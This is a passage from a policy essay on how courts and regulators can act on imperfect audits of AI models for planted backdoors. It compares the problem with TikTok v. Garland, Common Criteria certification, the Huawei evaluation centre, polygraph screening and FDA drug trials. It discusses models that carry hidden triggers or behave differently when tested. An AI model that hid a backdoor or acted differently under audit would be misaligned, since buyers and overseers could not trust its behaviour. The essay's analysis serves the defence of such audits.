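The Supreme Court had already shown in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) that the government can act on a prediction. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market. The government feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million American users. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do this.

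The justices upheld the law without dissent. They gave the government's judgement substantial respect and did not require proof that China had already used its power over ByteDance in this way. A reasonable inference from substantial evidence was enough. The Court relied on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence the government had filed.

The litigation also dealt with ByteDance's offer to let the American company Oracle inspect TikTok's source code. The government answered that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. The weakness of the proposed inspection counted against ByteDance, whereas in San Francisco nobody tested how strong the audits were.

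The government had a stronger claim to deference over TikTok than over Anthropic. Congress passed the TikTok law after the executive branch had spent years negotiating with ByteDance, which Chinese law can compel to cooperate. Hegseth designated Anthropic, an American company, within days of an ultimatum, while his department was in a contract dispute with it. A ban on Chinese AI models would probably look more like the TikTok case, particularly if Congress enacted it. The government would still have to explain what harm it predicted, because running downloaded weights on an American server doesn't send data to the Chinese developer.

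### State laws that put duties on developers

Three states have put some of the burden on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish frameworks on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk of a model used internally getting around human oversight, which comes close to sabotage. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

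New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

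These are mostly duties to produce information. A developer has to explain what it does about risk but, unlike a drug maker, it doesn't have to persuade a regulator that its product is safe before releasing it.

None of the three laws appears to define what a clean audit proves. An auditor in Illinois might confirm that a developer followed its own safety procedures without searching for backdoors in a particular model. The developer of the poisoned coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario could pass such an audit. If a customer sued, the report might help the developer show that it took reasonable care, but it would be little evidence about the weights. To make a clean result informative, a state would have to name the defects auditors must look for and require them to publish how often their methods catch those defects in model organisms.

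### Deference and pretext

Courts have good reason to defer to officials when audits are weak. If the government always had to show that a model was more likely than not compromised, it could never act on a flag from the example audit, even to protect a power grid.

But the same deference protects officials who restrict a model for some other reason, which harms buyers as well as the supplier. Suppose officials restrict every model the example audit flags and also 10% of the rest, sound or compromised, because they dislike the suppliers. They would restrict 46% of compromised models and 14.5% of sound ones. The chance that a restricted model is compromised would then be about 6%, compared with 14% if officials had restricted only flagged models. Restricting models on a pretext makes official warnings less informative, and buyers who notice, such as banks or allied governments, may ignore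 a genuine warning.

Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must separate genuine national security judgements from pretextual ones. Lin's ruling shows that a judge can look for pretext without estimating a miss rate or reassessing the military threat. Lin looked at whether the reasons came before the decision, whether the right official had assessed the risk, whether the government changed its story, and whether it acted as if it believed that story.

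Requiring the government to disclose its reasons beforehand would also help. Lin relied on an August 2026 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had labelled the lidar maker Hesai a Chinese military company without due process. Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. An official who really suspects a backdoor but has not found one can meet this requirement by explaining why the supplier is a likely saboteur, why the available audits could miss the defect and why a narrower restriction would not be enough. But disclosure would not stop every misuse of the power. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, an official could truthfully give a dispute over contract terms as the reason and still win.

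The government also needs much less evidence to stop buying a model than to stop others from using it. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. She ruled against it because it had also barred its contractors from all business with Anthropic and labelled the company a potential saboteur.

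## What cybersecurity certification shows about partial assurance

Governments have relied on security evaluations for decades when buying firewalls, smartcards and telephone equipment. Like AI audits, these evaluations miss flaws, but buyers have had much longer to learn how far to trust a clean result.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The main international system is the Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from his experience as an evaluator. The vendor first writes a security target, which sets out the parts of the product to be evaluated, the security functions they perform and the conditions they need. A laboratory then sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, tests it against the security target and searches for weaknesses. Finally, a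 national authority reviews the laboratory's work.

The certificate applies to one version of the product in one configuration, and only to the functions inside the boundary that the vendor drew. For example, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could reach its local network, so the evaluators had probably not tested its network connection. A buyer who plugged the camera into an ordinary office network would have relied on protection that nobody had assessed.

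Many countries grade evaluations by evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The official text, Common Criteria (2022), defines the levels by what evaluators examine and how strong an attacker they assume:

| Level | Official name | Main addition at this level | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product as sold, and a search for publicly known weaknesses | Not stated |
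| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured design | Moderate |
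| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design descriptions and a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

A higher level therefore means that evaluators examined more material, more rigorously. The extra scrutiny presumably lowers the miss rate, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, laboratories would have to evaluate products with flaws planted in them, as AI researchers do with model organisms, and the levels don't require this. So an official who learns that a chip passed at EAL5 can't turn that into a likelihood ratio.

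The United States has dropped the levels. Every product in a category must now meet the same published list of requirements, which makes products easier to compare but removes the option of a deeper examination.

Patel thinks buyers misunderstand the search for weaknesses more than any other part of the process. Under the American system, evaluators look up publicly known flaws that might affect the product, then test whether it has them, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. Buyers imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on it. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has little commercial reason to test more thoroughly. Researchers got past one certified PIN-entry device by making a small opening in the casing and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

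### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether certification levels predict security. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the certified products to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 products. In a sample they checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

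The certification level had almost no relationship with the number of flaws found while a certificate was valid. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.02 and not statistically significant. Higher levels were associated with less severe flaws, with a correlation of −0.28. For the vulnerability analysis requirement, the correlation with severity was −0.34.

One explanation is that deeper evaluations remove the worst flaws. Another is that careful vendors buy higher levels for products that were already better. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The count of 362 products is a lower bound, because many flaws never reach the database. Janovsky and colleagues also left smartcards out of this comparison because that industry rarely reports flaws there. The number of known flaws also depends partly on how hard outsiders have looked for them.

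These results are mildly encouraging for accidental flaws, but they offer little guidance on planted ones. A spy's backdoor that went undetected would not appear in a public database, so the product would count as free of flaws.

### ROCA and Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw known as ROCA in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if it is hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number. The chips chose primes that followed a pattern, so an attacker with only a public key could often work out the private one. Patel notes that evaluators had certified some of these chips as resistant to attackers with high attack potential.

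The pattern was visible in the public keys, so anyone who knew what to look for could have found it without opening a chip. The evaluators had far more access and still missed it, presumably because nobody had thought of this kind of flaw. Auditors given greater access to a model's weights could miss flaws for the same reason.

The ROCA flaw was in a software library that many products shared. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to it and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Evaluations that rely on the same earlier work share its blind spots, so a long list of certified products was weaker evidence that the library was sound than a buyer might have thought.

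Estonia's identity cards used the library too. In June 2017, an Austrian organisation's incident report went to all EU members and named two vulnerable products. The Estonian card contained a different chip, and the government did not learn that the card was affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. Officials could have made the connection sooner if they had had a full record of which products contained the library.

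Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, was much closer to a backdoor. Accredited laboratories validated products containing it under a government programme called FIPS 140. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number but infeasible to recover the number from the result. If the generator's secret state is s, it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ and derives its next state from sP.

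In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the two points could know a secret number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knew d could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits to recover sQ, then multiply it by d. The result is the generator's next state, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and anyone who has that state can predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody else can do this or tell from the points whether somebody knows d.

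Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, suggested that the US National Security Agency had arranged the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that September and later withdrew it. No public evidence proves that the agency holds d.

Validation could not have shown whether the algorithm contained a backdoor. The laboratories checked only that a product computed the published algorithm correctly, so a product that correctly reproduced the suspected backdoor would pass. According to the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a product had to use the suspect points to qualify. They also disclosed in December 2013 that the laboratories had missed a bug that stopped the generator in OpenSSL's own validated module from working at all in normal use.

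### Ten years of reading Huawei's source code

Britain examined Huawei, a supplier it distrusted, much more closely than any certificate requires. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could read Huawei's source code. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's dealings with the centre. From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre each year, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

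The board became less confident as the centre learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was content that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security, but in its July 2018 annual report it could provide "only limited assurance" of this.

Huawei's equipment had probably not got worse in between. In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that British officials had first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. The centre had described many of the same problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

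In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords. In the software for one 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

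The centre also could not show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Telephone equipment runs binaries, which engineers build from source code, so the centre wanted to build the binaries itself and check that they were equivalent to Huawei's. It first tried in 2011 but failed because Huawei had supplied only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied all of it since 2017, but its build process was so disorderly that by early 2019 the centre had succeeded with only one product, in a version no British operator could install. The board's *Annual Report 2020* put the number of successful product builds at eight.

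"Limited assurance" was therefore a fairly precise claim. It applied to equipment already in use, whose defects British experts understood reasonably well, and the board warned that the risks of new products would be harder to manage. The board also avoided treating the number of flaws as a measure of quality. Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2019, but the NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and a few badly written components. An official who ranked suppliers by the number of known flaws would have penalised Huawei partly because it was inspected most closely.

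### Poor engineering and state sabotage

The defects came from weak engineering, and many kinds of attacker could exploit them. In both 2019 and 2020, the board reported that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

That judgement covers only the defects the centre found. The equipment could still have contained a backdoor, and the poor code made one harder to rule out. If a saboteur had added one more memory error to a product that already had dozens, an inspector would have had little reason to single it out. A vulnerability is weak evidence of sabotage when careless programmers routinely produce the same kind. Qwen3-Coder's insecure code presents the same difficulty.

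British operators could act on the findings without settling the question of intent. They fixed some flaws and limited which parts of their networks outsiders could reach. When the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, the NCSC made Huawei patch them. Huawei's fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the original flaws in Britain.

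The repairs show that an audit can be useful beyond its effect on the decision to accept or restrict a product. The earlier calculation counted only that effect, so it would have undervalued HCSEC. It would also undervalue an AI model audit if the audit found a fault that the developer could then fix.

### Why Britain and the United States removed the equipment

In January 2020, after a year and a half of limited assurance, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G networks but let it supply up to 35% of the outer parts. The government reversed course on 14 July, when Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

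Dowden attributed the decision to a change in American export rules that May, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and the NCSC no longer felt able to vouch for the products' security. The American government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

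The test results seem to have affected the 2020 decisions only indirectly. The oversight board had no input into those decisions, and its earlier bad reports had led to limits on use but not to removal. The change in 2020 was that Britain expected to be less able to test future equipment. The centre had already begun to examine modified products in late 2019, and the board warned that the extra work on hardware might limit how many products it could analyse. An official who weighs audits by their error rates would reason in the same way, because the expected miss rate had risen even if the supplier was no more suspect than before.

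The centre kept working after the decision. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board reported sustained progress on individual problems but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. It also anticipated a new law that would let ministers restrict designated vendors, and so act on the supplier as well as the product.

The United States had no equivalent of HCSEC. When the House intelligence committee warned against Huawei and ZTE in 2012, it relied mainly on the companies' ties and their unsatisfactory answers to its questions. It also doubted that product testing could find flaws planted by a determined insider. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the eligible costs came to about $5 billion, and Congress did not provide for the rest until December 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee now cites that programme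 as a warning about Chinese AI models.

Britain had audited Huawei for a decade and still ordered its equipment removed, so the cost of a removal does not show that an audit would have saved the money.

### Screening people for spies

HCSEC also had to screen its own staff. The board's 2019 report mentions a recruit who started work on probation, then failed the security clearance and had to leave. Supervision had kept the risk small while the recruit worked there.

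Screening people for espionage is in one respect more like auditing a model than inspecting a router is, because a spy knows about the test and tries to pass it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was selling secrets to Moscow when he passed two polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the problem with an agency that has 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Suppose the agency can use the polygraph at a sensitive setting, which catches 80% of spies but flags 16% of loyal employees, or at a strict setting, which catches 20% of spies and flags only 0.39% of loyal employees. The results would be:

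| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies who pass | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flagged employees who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate or sideline about 200 loyal people for every spy it caught, while the strict setting would miss most of the spies. If wrongly removing a loyal employee counts as a loss of one unit and missing a spy as a loss of L units, the total loss from removing everyone flagged is 2L + 1,598 units at the sensitive setting and 8L + 39 at the strict one. The sensitive setting is better only if L is above about 260. If L is below about 20, the agency would do better not to use the polygraph.

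The National Research Council points out that an agency can also pay to investigate the people it flags instead of sacrificing their careers. This is often sensible for AI models too. A flag can lead to a deeper audit or a temporary limit on use, and either usually harms a sound supplier less than a ban would.

Another response is to test fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the department cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, the cut would reduce the number of loyal employees flagged from about 3,200 to 400 at most. If the department kept the test for posts where a spy could do the most harm, it would be testing where the loss ratio was highest. Officials could similarly reserve the audits that flag models most readily for models with access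 to sensitive systems.

### What carries over to AI models

A certificate for an AI model could reasonably state its scope, as Common Criteria certificates do, by identifying the exact weights, the defects the auditors looked for and the access they had. A buyer could then see that a model certified only against backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase had not passed a test for secret loyalty.

AI audits can also use graded claims. The oversight board's "limited assurance" was more useful than a pass or a fail because the board explained which equipment the assurance covered and why it was limited. Most certificates explain their scope and limits poorly. Patel observes that evaluators know which functions they tested thoroughly and which they barely tested, but the buyer sees only the word "certified", and the laboratory's full report is not published.

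Common Criteria's use of expiry dates is also worth copying. Its certificates usually stay on the list of certified products for five years, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). Methods of attack change in that time, as ROCA showed, even if downloaded weights do not. A certificate should also lapse when somebody retrains the model, so Airbnb could not rely on a certificate for the original Qwen model after customising it. This could create a dilemma that Patel describes for ordinary software, where customers must choose between installing a security fix, which takes them outside the certificate, and keeping a certified version with a known flaw.

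Auditors cannot inspect a model's weights the way engineers inspect code. HCSEC's engineers searched a base station's software for particular functions that copy data in memory and found that about 11% of the direct calls used unsafe versions. An auditor can read every number in a model's weights, but no individual number corresponds to an instruction such as "write weaker code for this customer". Patel argues that Common Criteria is also difficult to apply to models, because its requirements work best as lists that an evaluator can check one by one, such as the encryption methods a device accepts, and there is no complete list of a model's learned behaviour.

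HCSEC's check that source code and binaries matched has no practical equivalent for AI models. To confirm that a model's weights came from the training data the developer disclosed, an auditor would have to repeat an expensive training run, which might not produce identical weights even if the disclosure was accurate.

Huawei's equipment was in some respects easier to audit than a large language model. Dozens of cleared experts with access to readable code examined it for ten years, and their strongest conclusion about sabotage was that the flaws they had found did not look like it.

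## What drug regulation shows about deciding on imperfect tests

Every approved drug has passed clinical trials, and some still harm patients in ways the trials did not reveal. To deal with this, American law requires the manufacturer to prove that a drug is safe and effective before it goes on sale, and lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act on what it learns afterwards.

### How the burden moved to the maker

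Congress first required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that their drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, so if officials were unsure and did nothing, the drug could go on sale.

Thalidomide showed the danger of that rule. A German company began selling the sedative in 1957, pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. She still had not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to the defects in late 1961.

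In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The same amendments required "substantial evidence" that the drug works. An efficacy requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been campaigning against useless medicines, and the scandal won him the votes.

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, describes "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. These investigations usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery and wishful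 thinking.

Because all drugs have adverse effects, FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when used as the label describes. The law has never required proof that a drug does no harm. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The burden of proof is on the maker, as it is under the strict rule for AI models, but a drug maker has a standard it can meet.

### The two errors in a drug trial

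The FDA can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. According to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), trial designers conventionally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. They then make the trial large enough to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (its power).

These two rates don't determine how many approved drugs work, because that also depends on how many of the drugs tested work. The table assumes a power of 90% and independent trials:

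| Effective drugs among 1,000 tested | Successful trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that don't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

A second trial helps most when few of the drugs tested work, but it also rejects more of the effective ones.

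A weak test of effectiveness hurts the manufacturer. If a trial is too small, it will probably fail to show that the drug works, and the FDA will reject the drug, so the manufacturer has a good reason to pay for a larger trial. The incentive is reversed for side effects, because a small trial will probably find none. Audits for backdoors resemble the search for side effects, so a law that only required suppliers to produce a clean audit would reward them for choosing a weak one.

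### A side effect that a trial of 3,000 people would miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them has liver failure is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. If five million people then take the approved drug, about 500 will have liver failure. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would have had to test the drug on about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

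A trial can also miss a much more common harm if the harm looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and 1.5% have one with it. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, we would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it. Chance often produces a gap that size, so the trial has only about a 23% chance of detecting the harm at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

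The FDA accepts that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. It can ask for a larger trial or require further safety studies after approval.

Kaur cites thalidomide as one of the failures that led medicine to rely on a trial only in proportion to its statistical power. The principle is sound, but thalidomide also shows that statistical power is not enough. Even a trial of a million men would not have revealed that the drug causes birth defects. The drug's makers needed to study its effects in pregnancy, just as an auditor needs to test prompts that contain the trigger.

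### Accepting more error for deadlier diseases

The 2.5% limit treats every disease alike. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used Bayesian decision analysis to look for the limit that minimises the expected harm from the FDA's mistakes. They weighted the two errors using American data on the burden of each disease.

The best limit varied widely by disease. An earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put it at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and at about 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The standard limit was therefore too lenient for prostate cancer.

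A simpler example shows why. Take 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't, and a trial with 90% power at the 2.5% limit. Relaxing the limit to 10% raises the power of the same trial to 97.5%:

| Limit | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Loss if wrongly rejecting is 10 times as bad | Loss if wrongly approving is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 100 | 1,025 | 350 |
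| 10% | 100 | 25 | 350 | 1,025 |

For a fatal disease with no treatment, the first column of losses is probably closer to the truth, because patients who don't get an effective drug will die, while those who get a useless one lose relatively little. For a mild disease with good treatments, the second column is more plausible.

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a disease with no treatment is a job that no other model can do. Hugging Face was in roughly that position when it turned to GLM-5.2 after its breach. Restricting a sound model does much more harm in such a case than at a company that could quickly switch suppliers.

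A generous limit can also change which drugs companies test. At 27.9%, a company with a worthless drug for pancreatic cancer would have more than a one in four chance of passing. If that led more companies to test such drugs, a smaller share of tested drugs would work, and a successful trial would be weaker evidence that a drug works. Kaplow identified the same problem with standards of proof, and a regulator that relaxed its standard for AI audits would face it too.

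### The FDA's 2026 statements on evidence

Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) recounts that the FDA published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 but held back from doing so for drugs. The agency issued draft guidance for drugs in January 2026. A manufacturer and the FDA can now agree to judge a trial by the probability that the drug works, given the results and what they knew beforehand. If that probability is 98%, they must decide whether a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough.

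FDA's non-binding draft also describes a more ambitious option of choosing the success criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. Weighing an audit by the odds and the stakes involves the same calculation, so a major regulator now considers this approach respectable.

The FDA expects manufacturers to set and justify the starting probability, the equivalent of the base rate, before the trial and to test how much the conclusion depends on it. For Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, the main analysis drew on an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. Nobody has comparable data on backdoors in released models. The FDA also allows sceptical starting assumptions if closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, which supports counting a supplier's record against its next model.

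In February 2026, two senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally require one main trial instead of two. They acknowledged that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that a main trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and that researchers now understand how drugs work well enough to get reassurance in other ways. They also pointed out that several trials can all mislead if they share a poor design.

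The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs was a smaller change than it sounded, because Congress had allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single main trial. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, since 2017, novel drugs had most often been approved with one supporting study. Former senior officials still objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

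The draft guidance on substantial evidence followed in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes it as part of a wider effort to speed up clinical research. The guidance is more cautious than a simple one-trial rule, because FDA generally expects the trial to be unusually persuasive or to have strong supporting evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. If scientists poorly understand the disease and how the drug acts on it, the 2.5% limit may be too loose for a single trial, as the 20% in the earlier table suggests.

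FDA also observes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both. The same reasoning favours a second audit method over a repeat of the first. The argument for relying on one trial is harder to apply to audits. A drug company can often explain which enzyme its drug blocks and why that should help, but an auditor usually can't give a comparable explanation of why a model should be free of backdoors.

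The policy is still unsettled. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026) reports that comments on the draft closed on 22 September and that Prasad and Makary no longer hold their posts. It also reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency have argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that in July the FDA's acting commissioner said two other policies Makary had announced in journal articles were not official. The June draft is therefore a better guide to the agency's position than the February article.

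### Dealing with what the trials missed

Drug approval is often provisional in practice. Under accelerated approval, which BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* dates to 1992, the FDA can approve a drug based on an indirect sign of benefit and get a confirmatory trial later. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary note that deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the effect is visible in national cancer statistics.

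The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through registered doctors and pharmacies, with pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant. These restrictions let patients benefit from the drug because doctors know it causes severe birth defects and can keep it away from pregnant women. The buyer of an AI model can't avoid triggering a backdoor in this way if nobody has found the trigger.

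Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. These reports are good at revealing rare and striking harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young person, but much worse at revealing a rise in a common illness.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how long that can take. Merck began selling it in the United States in 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or, as Merck suggested, naproxen was preventing them. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

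The answer came from a trial that did compare Vioxx with a placebo, which Merck was running to see whether the drug prevented colon polyps. Among nearly 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

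The first trial's results had two possible explanations, as did the results of the tests of Qwen3-Coder's code. Repeating the trial with more patients would not have shown which explanation was right. Someone had to run a trial for which the two explanations predicted different results. Meanwhile, millions of people kept taking the drug because it was already approved and the evidence against it was ambiguous.

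### How approval changes the burden in practice

Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily, but other manufacturers have fought to keep their drugs on sale. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, after a trial of 463 women. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found almost no difference between Makena and a placebo. Women gave birth before 35 weeks in 11.0% of pregnancies with the drug and 11.5% with the placebo.

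Those results were public by 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer demanded a hearing, arguing that the drug might still help women at higher risk and should stay on sale during further research. It was the only approved treatment of its kind, and some doctors wanted to keep it. At the hearing in October 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023.

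If Makena had been a new drug, the same evidence would probably have kept it off the market, and any delay would have kept it off longer. Because it was already approved, it stayed on sale during each delay. The manufacturer was still supposed to confirm the drug's benefit, but in practice the FDA had to make the case for removing it. In December 2022, Congress made accelerated approvals easier to withdraw, but the change came too late to save much time with Makena.

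Officials who approve an AI model assuming they can remove it later should expect similar resistance. An ambiguous finding that would have stopped users from buying the model may not persuade them to pay for a replacement.

### Whether an FDA for AI would work

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA's history, define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a minimum set of experiments. They argue that simply copying it for the most advanced AI models would be a poor fit. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because several companies may build, modify and deploy the same model. They might also not know which harms to test for, and a harm could spread beyond the people who chose to use the product. Carpenter and Ezell leave open adopting approval regulation later,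 since better tests and experience with other AI rules might overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for serious consideration of approval regulation, but it recommends introducing several supporting measures first. It also points out that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals are encouraging for narrow products whose accuracy doctors can measure, but they are much less relevant to a general model that might misbehave only when its input contains a particular company's name.

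The analogy is also weak for backdoors because a drug can't recognise a clinical trial and behave differently in it, as a model may do in a test. Doctors and patients can, which is why trials often hide who is getting the drug, but it is harder to hide a test from a model if the prompts give it away.

A drug company wants its drug to work, so although it may play down bad results, it has almost no reason to make a drug that secretly poisons certain patients. The FDA can therefore let companies run their own trials and then check the data. An AI supplier that had planted a backdoor would want the model to pass the audit and misbehave later, so a government that suspected sabotage could not safely leave the audit to the supplier.

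Finally, a drug's side effects usually recur. In the liver failure example, the FDA might notice a pattern after 20 or 30 of the 500 cases and prevent most of the rest. But a backdoor in an AI model that is meant for one power grid on one day of a crisis might never act before that day. Years of trouble-free use by a million other customers would reveal almost nothing about it, and a report filed within 15 days would come too late to prevent the damage.

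Drug-style monitoring works better for models when the defect appears often and nobody is trying to hide it. A model that writes weaker code for certain clients is a reasonable candidate for such monitoring, because investigators could count the flaws across thousands of programs and compare one group of clients with another. Recalling the model would still do less than recalling a drug, because the code the model had already written would keep running.

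## What would make an audit deserve more weight

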